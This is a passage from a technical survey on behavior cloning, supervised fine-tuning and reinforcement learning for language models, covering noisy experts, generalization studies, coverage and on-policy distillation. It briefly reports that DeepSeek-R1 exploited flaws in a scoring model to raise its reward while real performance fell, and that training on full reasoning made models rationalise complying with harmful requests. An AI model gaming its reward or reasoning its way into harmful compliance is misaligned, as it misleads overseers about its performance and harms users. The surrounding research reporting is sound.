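For systems that are not stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues added a small random push to each of the expert's actions but recorded only the action the expert intended. The expert then had to recover from the pushes, so the recordings include examples of recovery. The training data also include episodes without pushes, because the disturbed episodes tend to drift away from the expert's normal path.

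Like Pomerleau's shifted images, this supplies examples of recovery without letting the learner drive. But nobody has to calculate these examples, because the expert actually goes off course and responds.

The pushes do not need to explore every state. Like the learner's errors, they affect the system only through its actions, so they move the system most in the directions where the learner's mistakes would grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for smooth policies and systems, training on an equal mixture of episodes with and without pushes keeps the error in use at most proportional to the training error times the horizon. The error therefore grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially, and the method requires only one round of data collection.

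In HalfCheetah, the method did about as well as DAgger and another method that collects data in several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, those methods sometimes did worse than simple random pushes. Larger pushes helped, within limits, but only when the training labels were the intended actions. Training on the disturbed actions failed badly. Zhang and colleagues add that random pushes may be undesirable for robots that do very delicate work, and that a real car would need room to be pushed safely.

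### A noisy expert

In those recordings, the labels were correct even when the movements were wrong. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), Sriraman, Liu and colleagues studied experts who sometimes choose wrongly. They wanted to explain why on-policy distillation often beats training on a teacher's written solutions, even when the student shares the teacher's architecture and could represent the teacher exactly.

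In their model, a clean expert π* knows the right action, but the learner has access only to

(1 − η) × π* + η × ν,

where η is the noise level and ν is the distribution of the wrong or random actions. With η = 0.05, the learner sees the clean expert's choice 95 percent of the time and a draw from ν the other 5 percent. The aim is to do as well as the clean expert. A learner content to match the noisy one could use ordinary cloning, with Foster and colleagues' guarantee.

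The number of recordings that offline copying needs grows in proportion to

(1 − η)^−(H + 2).

At 5 percent noise, this factor is about 190 for 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200 steps. At 1 percent, it is only 2.8 and 7.6, so the problem becomes serious when an episode is likely to contain several errors. Sriraman and colleagues also proved that no offline method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works and the clean expert is deterministic.

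This happens because a wrong action changes the rest of the recording. The probability that a 100-step episode has no noisy actions is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about one in 170. For 200 steps, it is about one in 28,500. If every noisy action leads somewhere the clean expert would never go, nearly all recordings end in the wrong place, and very few show what to do near the end of a successful episode.

If the learner acts and the noisy expert only labels the states it reaches, a wrong label does no such damage. The label may be wrong at step 10, but the learner carries out its own action, and step 11 is unaffected. Repeated visits to the same state also give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, provided the noise is limited. The number of episodes needed is then at most on the order of

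H² log M / (ε²(1 − η)²),

where ε is the accepted error, measured by the squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert's episodes. For a deterministic expert the horizon disappears altogether, even if the learner does not know the noise level, as long as the noise is not too strong or too concentrated on one wrong action.

This is the opposite of Foster and colleagues' conclusion about corrections, but the two results are compatible because they cover different cases. Asking the expert about the learner's own states offers no general advantage when the expert is clean and realizable, but the advantage can be exponential when the expert is noisy and the learner wants to do better than it.

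### Modular addition and GSM8K

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that adds 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running total. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20 percent of the time and wrote only random digits after its first error. About three in 1,000 recorded solutions would therefore be correct throughout.

Most methods worked with a clean teacher, and cloning learned fastest. With the noisy teacher, cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions, and standard on-policy distillation also failed. Both versions of NAIL, the researchers' own method, reached perfect accuracy.

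NAIL and standard distillation both train on the student's own text, but in NAIL the student always writes its most probable token, while in standard distillation it draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. In this experiment, those random draws often led to an early mistake, and the teacher's advice about everything after it was useless. The student therefore needed to reach states where the teacher's advice was useful, as well as get advice on its own states. The noise in the teacher's advice was deliberately severe, whereas a real teacher can often recover after a slip.

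The second test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version. The researchers made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. The teacher's accuracy was 59.89 percent at a temperature of 1 and zero at 4.

All the online methods did much better than cloning, even with the cleaner teacher. This does not contradict the theory for clean experts, because the smaller student may be unable to represent the teacher. With the noisy teacher, only one version of NAIL achieved more than trivial accuracy, while cloning and both versions of standard distillation stayed at zero.

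That version had another advantage over cloning because it used the teacher's probability for each token the student proposed, while cloning used only the tokens sampled from the teacher. A higher temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities but does not change their order, so the teacher's best token still has the highest probability. In the addition task, however, the other version of NAIL learned from single tokens sampled from the noisy teacher and still reached perfect accuracy, so the choice of states was enough to account for the difference in that task.

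## Language models trained on worked solutions or by reinforcement, 2025 to 2026

In the GSM8K experiment, the students learned only from a teacher's tokens. Developers can also let a language model attempt each problem and reward it for correct answers. Since 2025, researchers have compared the two methods on the same models and disagreed about how much supervised training can do.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on complete written solutions is a form of behavior cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

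In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and a program gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Attempt i receives the weight

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training raises the probability of an attempt's tokens if the attempt's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, and each success has a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, though it could still learn something from a written solution.

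### Copying DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes two models that DeepSeek built on a base model with 671 billion parameters. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero solved 77.9 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high school students. DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and R1 solved 79.8 percent.

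DeepSeek then tested whether a smaller model could do as well by going through large-scale reinforcement learning itself. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, in two ways. One version made 512 attempts at problems in mathematics, code and science in each of more than 10,000 training steps, or over 5 million attempts in all. The other went through SFT on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and no reinforcement learning. These are the percentages they solved:

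| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B, SFT on R1's solutions | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The copy did better than the model that learned by trial and error on every test, but it did not match R1.

The supervised training data depended on earlier reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that a version of R1 already trained by reinforcement learning wrote candidate solutions. The developers kept the best ones and added examples of other kinds of task. By DeepSeek's figures, training R1-Zero and R1 took about 142,000 GPU hours, while creating the supervised data took 5,000. Copying therefore takes little compute once a good teacher model exists. DeepSeek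 drew a similar conclusion, but added that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The comparison also favored the copy in another way, because its teacher was about 20 times its size. Some of the advantage may come from what the larger model learned in pretraining. A stage in R1's own development avoids this problem. After a round of reinforcement learning, an intermediate version solved 74.0 percent of the AIME problems. DeepSeek had it write solutions, filtered them, and went back to the original base model for SFT on the enlarged dataset. The resulting model solved 78.1 percent without any reinforcement learning of its own. Here teacher and student were the same size, and the filtering may explain why the student did slightly better. (The survey describes this stage as continuing from the reinforcement-trained version, which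 would make the result less informative.)

A student model may need far fewer than 800,000 examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning of the same 32-billion-parameter base model on R1's solutions to 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. As the title indicates, this can work better than applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. So few examples probably teach a way of working through problems more than mathematics itself.

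### A card game with new rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that does well on familiar kinds of problem still does well when the rules change. It used two tasks, each in a text version and a version with images.

In the card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each exactly once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For example, a king, a 10 and two 2s can make 24 as 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 under the training rule, but require something like 13 + 10 + 2 ÷ 2 under the test rule. The prompt always stated which rule applied.

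In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It gave its moves as compass directions during training and as turns such as "left" or "slightly right" in the test.

The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. They first gave it some SFT, then continued from that point with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. In reinforcement learning, a checking program responded to each answer and the model could try again. The results under the new rules were as follows, with success rates for the card game and the accuracy of individual moves for navigation:

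| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. In the card game, reinforcement learning gained only three or four points, so the model was still far from having learned general arithmetic. The most striking result is in navigation, where the model could use the new moves before SFT and almost completely lost that ability afterward.

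Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. Training on black cards with reinforcement learning raised the success rate on red cards from 23.6 to 41.2 percent, while SFT lowered it to 13.7 percent. Training on routes in New York with reinforcement learning raised the score on routes in other cities from 16.7 to 77.8 percent, while SFT lowered it to 11.1 percent.

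The supervised data had poor task coverage because the rule never changed in training, so a model could predict every solution without reading the rule. But reinforcement learning also used a single rule in training, so poor coverage cannot be the whole explanation.

Two results limit what the experiment shows about SFT in general. In the image version of the card game, SFT did poorly even under the training rule, and ten more runs with different settings did not fix this. Memorization cannot explain this failure, because the model had trained on that rule. Reinforcement learning also helped much less when the model had fewer tries. In the text version of the game, it improved the score under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten tries per problem, but by only 0.48 points with one.

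Reinforcement learning also needed SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, disorganized answers that the checking program could not score. When they started from a model with too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's performance under the new rule, and the model kept applying the old one.

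### Longer training and better solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026) that earlier studies had often stopped SFT too soon, used poor solutions or started from weak models. For instance, Chu and colleagues had trained without long written reasoning.

Ren and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on solutions to 20,480 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, including all its exploratory reasoning, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. After one pass through the data, the smaller model did much better at mathematics but improved little or not at all on some other tasks and got worse on a few, which is the usual pattern.

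They then continued for eight passes. Scores on programming, science and instruction following often fell at first but ended above those of the base model. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive ideas, apparently because it had learned to imitate the length of the reasoning but not yet to use that reasoning. Later its answers became shorter and more accurate.

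Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones when the number of training steps was fixed. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 59.9 percent on GPQA Diamond. One pass through 20,000 examples gave 48.0 and 46.8 percent. Overtraining lowered scores broadly only with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased.

The kind of solution made an even bigger difference:

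| Training data for Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Full reasoning and solution | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Full reasoning for a number game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

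The human-written solutions were short and often skipped steps. Training on them made the model worse at every task in the table, so researchers who used only such data could easily conclude that SFT does not generalize.

Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, resembles the card game that Chu and colleagues used. Yet SFT on Countdown nearly tripled the AIME score and improved performance in programming and science. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Ren and colleagues used a stronger model and did not change the rules of the game. But they do show that SFT on a narrow task can teach broader skills. The Countdown solutions include steps such as trying combinations, recognizing that they fail and going back, which are useful in other tasks too.

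Full reasoning may help for the same reason that Pomerleau's shifted images did. When it includes wrong turns, it shows how to recover from them, while a polished solution contains no mistakes and therefore no examples of recovery.

The model also had to be strong enough to benefit. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the full solutions. The largest improved across many tasks, while the smallest gained little or got worse and kept writing overlong answers. Size was not the only factor, since training on Countdown barely helped the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.5, which was weaker at reasoning to begin with.

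Training on full reasoning also made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. They often generated reasoning that justified complying, for example that the request was educational. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning weakened safety much less. Broad transfer from SFT can therefore include unintended behavior.

Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO using the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests and had mixed results on general abilities. But they do not conclude that SFT is better in general, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward. The SFT model also trained on solutions from a stronger teacher, while the GRPO model had to generate its own.

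### As many solutions as attempts

Reinforcement learning usually trains on several attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often uses one solution. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of the difference in generalization comes from the number of responses per problem.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 17,391 mathematics problems and tested on five sets of mathematics problems and twelve other tasks, including science, planning and questions in Chinese. GRPO, with eight attempts per problem, raised the mathematics average from 42.7 to 50.9. It also raised the average on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, although the training problems were all mathematics.

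They then went back to the base model and trained it by SFT, using solutions either from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, or from the Qwen2.5-7B model they had just trained by reinforcement learning. With one correct solution per solved problem, SFT on either dataset gave about the same mathematics score as reinforcement learning but did not match it on the other tasks.

Next, Hou and colleagues increased the number of solutions. The reinforcement learning run had produced 39,623 correct solutions. SFT on the same number of correct solutions, distributed over the problems in the same way, came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks. They then added 98,641 wrong solutions to match the total number of attempts, about 138,000. The averages on the twelve other tasks were:

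| Source of the solutions | One per problem | About 138,000 in total |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% reinforcement-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The best mixture scored 0.6 points above reinforcement learning's 43.8. That difference is too small to show that SFT was better, so it is safer to conclude that SFT matched reinforcement learning. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, and the researchers did not repeat the training to measure variation between runs. The best proportion of reinforcement-trained data also varied between experiments. It was 70 percent with one solution per problem, and 50 percent when the researchers repeated the larger experiment with Qwen3-8B.

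Training longer on the correct solutions alone did not have the same effect. Three passes through them took nearly as much computation as one pass through all 138,000 solutions, but gave a lower score on the other tasks. This does not necessarily conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition helps, because the larger dataset also repeated each problem about eight times, with a different solution each time.

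Wrong solutions helped, which is surprising because SFT trains a model to imitate them in full. Hou and colleagues used two language models to grade samples of these solutions, and 82 to 91 percent were rated as having mostly sound steps. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with correct ones did not improve the result.

### Rare methods and readable answers

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more solutions per problem partly to rare methods. A language model labeled the methods in the training solutions and found 138, from factoring to generating functions. A few were very common and most were rare. In the data from the reinforcement-trained model, 101 methods appeared at least 100 times with one solution per problem, and 132 did with eight.

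To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained another model without the solutions that used rare methods. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, this model used rare methods in 455 answers, 40 of them correct, while the model trained on the full range used them in 550, 108 of them correct. So the rare examples affected how the model worked on other tasks, but these counts do not measure how much those examples contributed to the overall average.

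A simplified mathematical model supports the same explanation. Each problem has K correct methods, and the test contains problems that only one of them can solve. If a method makes up at least 1/log K of the supervised data, SFT teaches the model to use it almost perfectly. If its share is 1/K or less, the trained model answers correctly at most half the time. For K = 100, the thresholds are about 22 percent and 1 percent. Reinforcement learning teaches all the methods equally well, because any correct answer earns the reward.

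But the proof assumes that reinforcement learning uses the exact average reward over every possible answer, so it doesn't need to find rare methods by trial and error. Real training samples only a few attempts per problem and can miss such methods. AlphaGo's reinforcement learning had the opposite tendency, concentrating on a single best move where human players considered several.

Some of what looks like better reasoning on new tasks may be better formatting, which Chu and colleagues also found to be essential. Four of the twelve tasks account for 88 percent of the improvement from reinforcement learning, and scores on the other eight rose by an average of 1.7 points. On MMLU-Pro, one of the four, the base model scored 9.2 percent and the reinforcement-trained model 45.7 percent. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1 percent. The questions have up to ten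 options, so random guessing would earn about 10 percent. A model that scores far below that is probably failing to give its answers in a form that the scoring program recognizes.

### Where the best solutions came from

Hou and colleagues' experiment is good evidence against the idea that SFT can only memorize. The student started from the same base model as the reinforcement learning run but was trained without rewards, by ordinary behavior cloning on suitable data. It performed about as well as the reinforcement learning model on unfamiliar tasks.

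But those data came mostly from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. When all 138,000 solutions came from Qwen3-14B, the average score was only 36.7, less than three points above the untrained model. The researchers also used records from the reinforcement learning run to decide how many correct and wrong solutions to include for each problem. SFT reproduced the result of the reinforcement learning search but did not replace the search. Lee and colleagues' transformer likewise learned from agents that had already found the goals in the Dark Room.

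Matching the number of attempts does not ensure that the methods used the same total resources. The SFT route included the original reinforcement learning run, followed by the writing of new solutions and a second round of training.

A stronger test would use only correct solutions from the base model before any reinforcement learning. If these worked equally well, the search would have contributed little beyond selecting what the model could already do. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions a related method, STaR, which repeatedly trains a model on its own solutions that reach the right answer. STaR's loss is supervised, but the model still learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. Compared with GRPO's weights, STaR's are simply 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one.

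The reinforcement-trained model may have been a better teacher than Qwen3-14B because its text was more like the student's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards On-Policy SFT* that reinforcement learning generalizes better than SFT mainly because it trains on the model's own text. SFT can train a model on text very unlike anything it would write, which may damage what it learned in pretraining.

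To identify such text, they give each token the score

log p + H,

where p is the model's probability for the token and H, the entropy, measures how uncertain the model is at that point. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1. If the model considers ten tokens equally likely, the score is 0, and the token is no surprise. If the model gives another token a probability of 0.9, the score is about −2. Their version of SFT almost ignores tokens like the second one.

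They also rewrite solutions in the model's own style. For each token, the program gets two predictions from the model, one made with the reference answer and one without it. It follows the first where that prediction is confident and moves toward the second where it is not. With both changes, SFT did better than several methods that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. This needs no reinforcement-trained teacher, but those results do not show that it can match online reinforcement learning. Ignoring unlikely tokens is also risky, since they may be the ones that contain something new. Zhao and colleagues value outside solutions because these can introduce behavior the model would not reliably produce by itself.

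### Tasks that are hard or slow to score

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the answer immediately. DeepSeek had more difficulty with writing and other open-ended tasks, where a second model had to score R1's answers. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because R1 had learned to exploit flaws in the second model's scoring. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek therefore used supervised data written with human help and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

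Long agent tasks, such as editing a program, running tests and revising the work, may have a reliable reward, but each attempt takes a long time to evaluate. DeepSeek gave this as the reason it had used little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 solved 49.2 percent of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0 percent for the company's earlier model, which lacked R1's reasoning training. On AIME, R1 scored 79.8 percent and the earlier model 39.2 percent.

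R1's training stages give some evidence of what each method contributed to performance on software tasks. The SFT stage that added software engineering examples raised the score on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing, from 25.6 to 44.8 percent. The final round of reinforcement learning raised it to 53.3 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, the same SFT stage added only one point and the final round added 3.6. These figures come from one model in early 2025, and its final round covered many kinds of task, so they are weak evidence about agents since trained by reinforcement directly on long tasks.

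Sriraman and colleagues showed that copying, too, becomes harder on long tasks if the expert makes mistakes. A slow or expensive reward is therefore a reason to use demonstrations, but it does not make them sufficient.

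## What a language model must cover before reinforcement learning, 2025 to 2026

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model sometimes does, so the supervised training that comes first determines where reinforcement learning can start. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts is about 47 percent for p = 0.01 but only 0.6 percent for p = 0.0001. At the lower probability, the model would need about 6,400 attempts to have the same chance. Practice on easier problems may raise p on harder ones, but the model must first solve some of the easier ones.

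Researchers measure this with *pass@K*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

### Why log loss can mislead

Pretraining and SFT both minimize the log loss, but two models with the same log loss can be very different starting points. In this invented example, each problem has one correct solution, and the training data contain it:

| | Model A | Model B |
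|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct solution | 0.5 on every problem | 1 on 90% of problems, 0.001 on the rest |
| Average log loss | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pass@1 | 50% | 90% |
| Pass@64 | 100% | 91% |

Model B is more accurate now, but on the problems it gets wrong, it would rarely produce an answer that reinforcement learning could reward. Model A could improve on all of those problems.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, describe this difference with the *coverage profile*,

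Cov_N = P[ π_D(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N ].

Let x be a prompt, y a whole answer drawn from the training data, π_D the answer's probability in the data and π its probability under the model. The coverage profile, Cov_N, is the share of answers in the data that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data, so lower is better. At N = 100, it is 0 for model A and 0.1 for model B. The concentrability coefficient in offline reinforcement learning also compares two probabilities, but it uses the worst ratio, while the coverage profile measures how often the ratio is at least N.

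Chen and colleagues prove that a low Cov_N is enough for a model to do well when it can make about N attempts and keep the best one, and that in the worst case a low Cov_N is also necessary. The connection to reinforcement learning is less settled, but *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi that reinforcement learning needs good coverage in many cases.

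The log loss averages the logarithm of the same ratio, and it adds up over the tokens of an answer. The general bound that connects the two is

Cov_N ≤ (excess log loss) / log(N/e),

where the excess is measured against a perfect model of the data. If the excess is 0.01 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has an excess of 10. To guarantee that the model covers half the answers, N must then be about 1.3 billion. For 2,000 tokens it must be about 6 × 10¹⁷. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on finding paths through graphs, the excess did grow in proportion to the length of the answer, but coverage hardly changed. They also found that coverage could get worse during training while the log loss kept improving.

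Log loss and coverage can differ greatly when an answer is rare. If an answer makes up 0.1 percent of the data, there is a 61 percent chance that 500 training examples don't include it. The best-fitting model may then give it probability zero, which makes the expected log loss infinite even though the model fails to cover only 0.1 percent of the answers.

### What next-token training guarantees

The main theorem shows that minimizing the log loss tends to produce good coverage anyway. In a simple case, the learner chooses among M models, one of which matches the data exactly. For N of at least 8, the model with the lowest log loss on n examples has, with probability at least 1 − δ,

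Cov_N at most on the order of log(M/δ) / n.

The length of the answers does not appear. For some richer classes of model, the bound also shrinks as N grows.

The proof compares each model with the true distribution. If a model gives a recorded answer at most 1/N of its true probability, its log likelihood on that answer is at least log N lower than the true distribution's. If this happens often, the model's gains on other answers are too small to offset this, so it can't be the best fit.

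The theorem assumes that the data contain good answers reasonably often, since a model can't learn to cover solutions that nobody wrote down. It also describes the best-fitting model, whereas real training takes a limited number of small steps. For a simplified language model, Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can worsen as sequences get longer under ordinary training steps, and that controlling step size can remove this dependence on length.

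### Changing SFT to prepare for reinforcement learning

SFT keeps raising the probability of a recorded solution even when the model already produces it easily. That extra probability has to come from other answers, some of which may be useful later. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, changed the procedure to limit this effect:

1. Before training, the program records the model's loss on every solution.
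2. For each batch, it calculates how much the loss on each solution has fallen since then.
3. It leaves out a fraction of the batch, the solutions whose loss has fallen most, and trains on the others as usual.

The first experiment used graphs with exactly eight valid paths, and the SFT data always chose one of the eight by a fixed rule. Ordinary SFT had the best log loss and pass@1. TailSFT and two simpler filters that ignored the starting loss had much better pass@8 than ordinary SFT. TailSFT did slightly worse than the simpler filters because all eight paths were equally likely at the start, so the starting loss carried no useful information.

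OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, was then fine-tuned on one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets. TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and test, by up to 16.8 points, and lowered it in the other three by 0.2 to 2.7 points. Changes in pass@1 were mixed.

The programming test MBPP+ shows why a lower pass@1 may be worth accepting. After SFT, each model went through the same reinforcement learning with GRPO:

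| SFT dataset and method | Pass@1 before | Pass@16 before | Pass@1 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, ordinary SFT | 53.0% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| BigCode, TailSFT | 51.4% | 78.8% | 73.5% |
| Magicoder, ordinary SFT | 55.4% | 75.3% | 70.5% |
| Magicoder, TailSFT | 54.6% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct, ordinary SFT | 58.3% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| OpenCodeInstruct, TailSFT | 55.8% | 82.4% | 76.3% |

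In all three pairs, the model that was less accurate before reinforcement learning was more accurate afterward. TailSFT finished 2.6 and 1.2 points ahead on two sets of mathematics problems. These runs used only four attempts per problem, and the benefit might be smaller with more attempts because ordinary SFT models would also succeed more often.

Malladi and colleagues also offer a way to predict when TailSFT will help, by estimating the pass@16 that ordinary SFT loses and gains on problems the original model sometimes solves. The losses exceeded the gains in 11 of the 18 combinations. TailSFT improved coverage in ten of these and left it essentially unchanged in the other.

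### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

AlphaGo Zero found strong moves without training on human games. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether reinforcement learning does anything similar for language models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the mathematics test Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256)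 fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found sound reasoning for 24. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its original version at every number of attempts they tried, so copying a stronger teacher had extended the range of problems it could solve.

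A small experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the original model solved more problems with 64 attempts.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities comes from tasks where researchers control what the model already knows. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that had first learned the component skills gained an advantage from reinforcement learning that persisted even at 512 attempts per problem. For a model that had only memorized combined tasks without learning those skills, the advantage disappeared by 32 attempts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown could solve larger problems and build expressions with structures absent from training.

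Reinforcement learning has produced new combinations of skills more readily than new strategies. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained on programming tasks solved 60 to 70 percent of problems for some unfamiliar combinations of skills, but almost none of the problems that required qualitatively new behavior. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where models did not reliably combine even the skills they had learned separately. These results come from particular models and fairly short training runs, so they don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

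Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "new." A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it could produce nearly anything. If training raises the probability of a solution from one in a billion to one in ten, it has only made an existing possibility more likely, but in practice the model can do something it couldn't do before. Zhao and colleagues call this *effective* support expansion, meaning that useful behavior becomes likely enough to appear in a realistic number of attempts.

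In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the individual tokens behind Qwen3-4B-Base's improvement from reinforcement learning, which had raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They first tried to sharpen the original model without training, by sampling in a way that favored whole answers to which it already assigned high probability, but this did not consistently improve its AIME results.

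They then let the original model write, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4 percent of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4 percent, which recovered 90.5 percent of the full gain. Making the original model begin with the word "Alright" alone recovered 35 percent of the gain. A single token can have a large effect because every later token depends on it.

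With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the reinforcement-trained model solved 61.4 percent. Most of the gain in accuracy is therefore possible without losing as much variety. However, the mixture takes more compute than either model alone because it has to run both for every token.

### When many answers are correct

A student does not need to copy its teacher exactly, because a mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions and the student needs only one. But Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behavior cloning depends on the number of policies the expert might be following. This number is enormous for written solutions, because a policy includes the expert's wording, punctuation and choice of method.

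Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, assume a limited number of possible rules for what counts as correct, but nothing about how the expert chooses among correct answers. They prove that under these assumptions, fitting the demonstrations by maximum likelihood can fail even if the expert is always right.

For illustration, take one question with 200 possible answers and two possible rules:

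- Rule 1 accepts answers 1 to 101. This is the true rule.
- Rule 2 accepts answer 1 and answers 102 to 200, which makes 100 answers.

The expert always gives answer 1. The learner chooses between two policies, each with its own rule, and each policy picks at random among the answers its rule accepts. Answer 1 has probability 1/101 under the first policy and 1/100 under the second, so every demonstration favors the second. However many demonstrations it sees, the learner ends up with the second policy, which is right 1 percent of the time. If it gave only answer 1, which both rules accept, it would always be right.

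A larger set of policies could include the expert's, but it could also include policies that fit the demonstrations and answer new questions incorrectly. Suppose one rule accepts only "0" and another accepts both "0" and "1." An expert who always answers "0" is consistent with both rules, so a learner that only has to fit the demonstrations may answer "1" to a new question even if only "0" is correct.

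Joshi and colleagues give a different learning method, which needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rules. That number does not depend on how many answers are correct, because the method doesn't try to reproduce the expert's distribution. This result is theoretical, and ordinary SFT may do much better on real text than in these examples.

Even the failed policy could be a useful start for reinforcement learning. It is right 1 percent of the time, so it has a 47 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. But the number of acceptable wordings grows exponentially with the length of the answer, and for long answers the corresponding guarantee becomes too weak to help.

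### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation also relaxes the demand to copy everything a teacher does. It works as follows:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer, or part of one.
2. The teacher model processes the same text and calculates the probability it would have given each token.
3. Each token gets the score log π_T − log π_S, where π_T is the teacher's probability for it and π_S is the student's.
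4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new answers.

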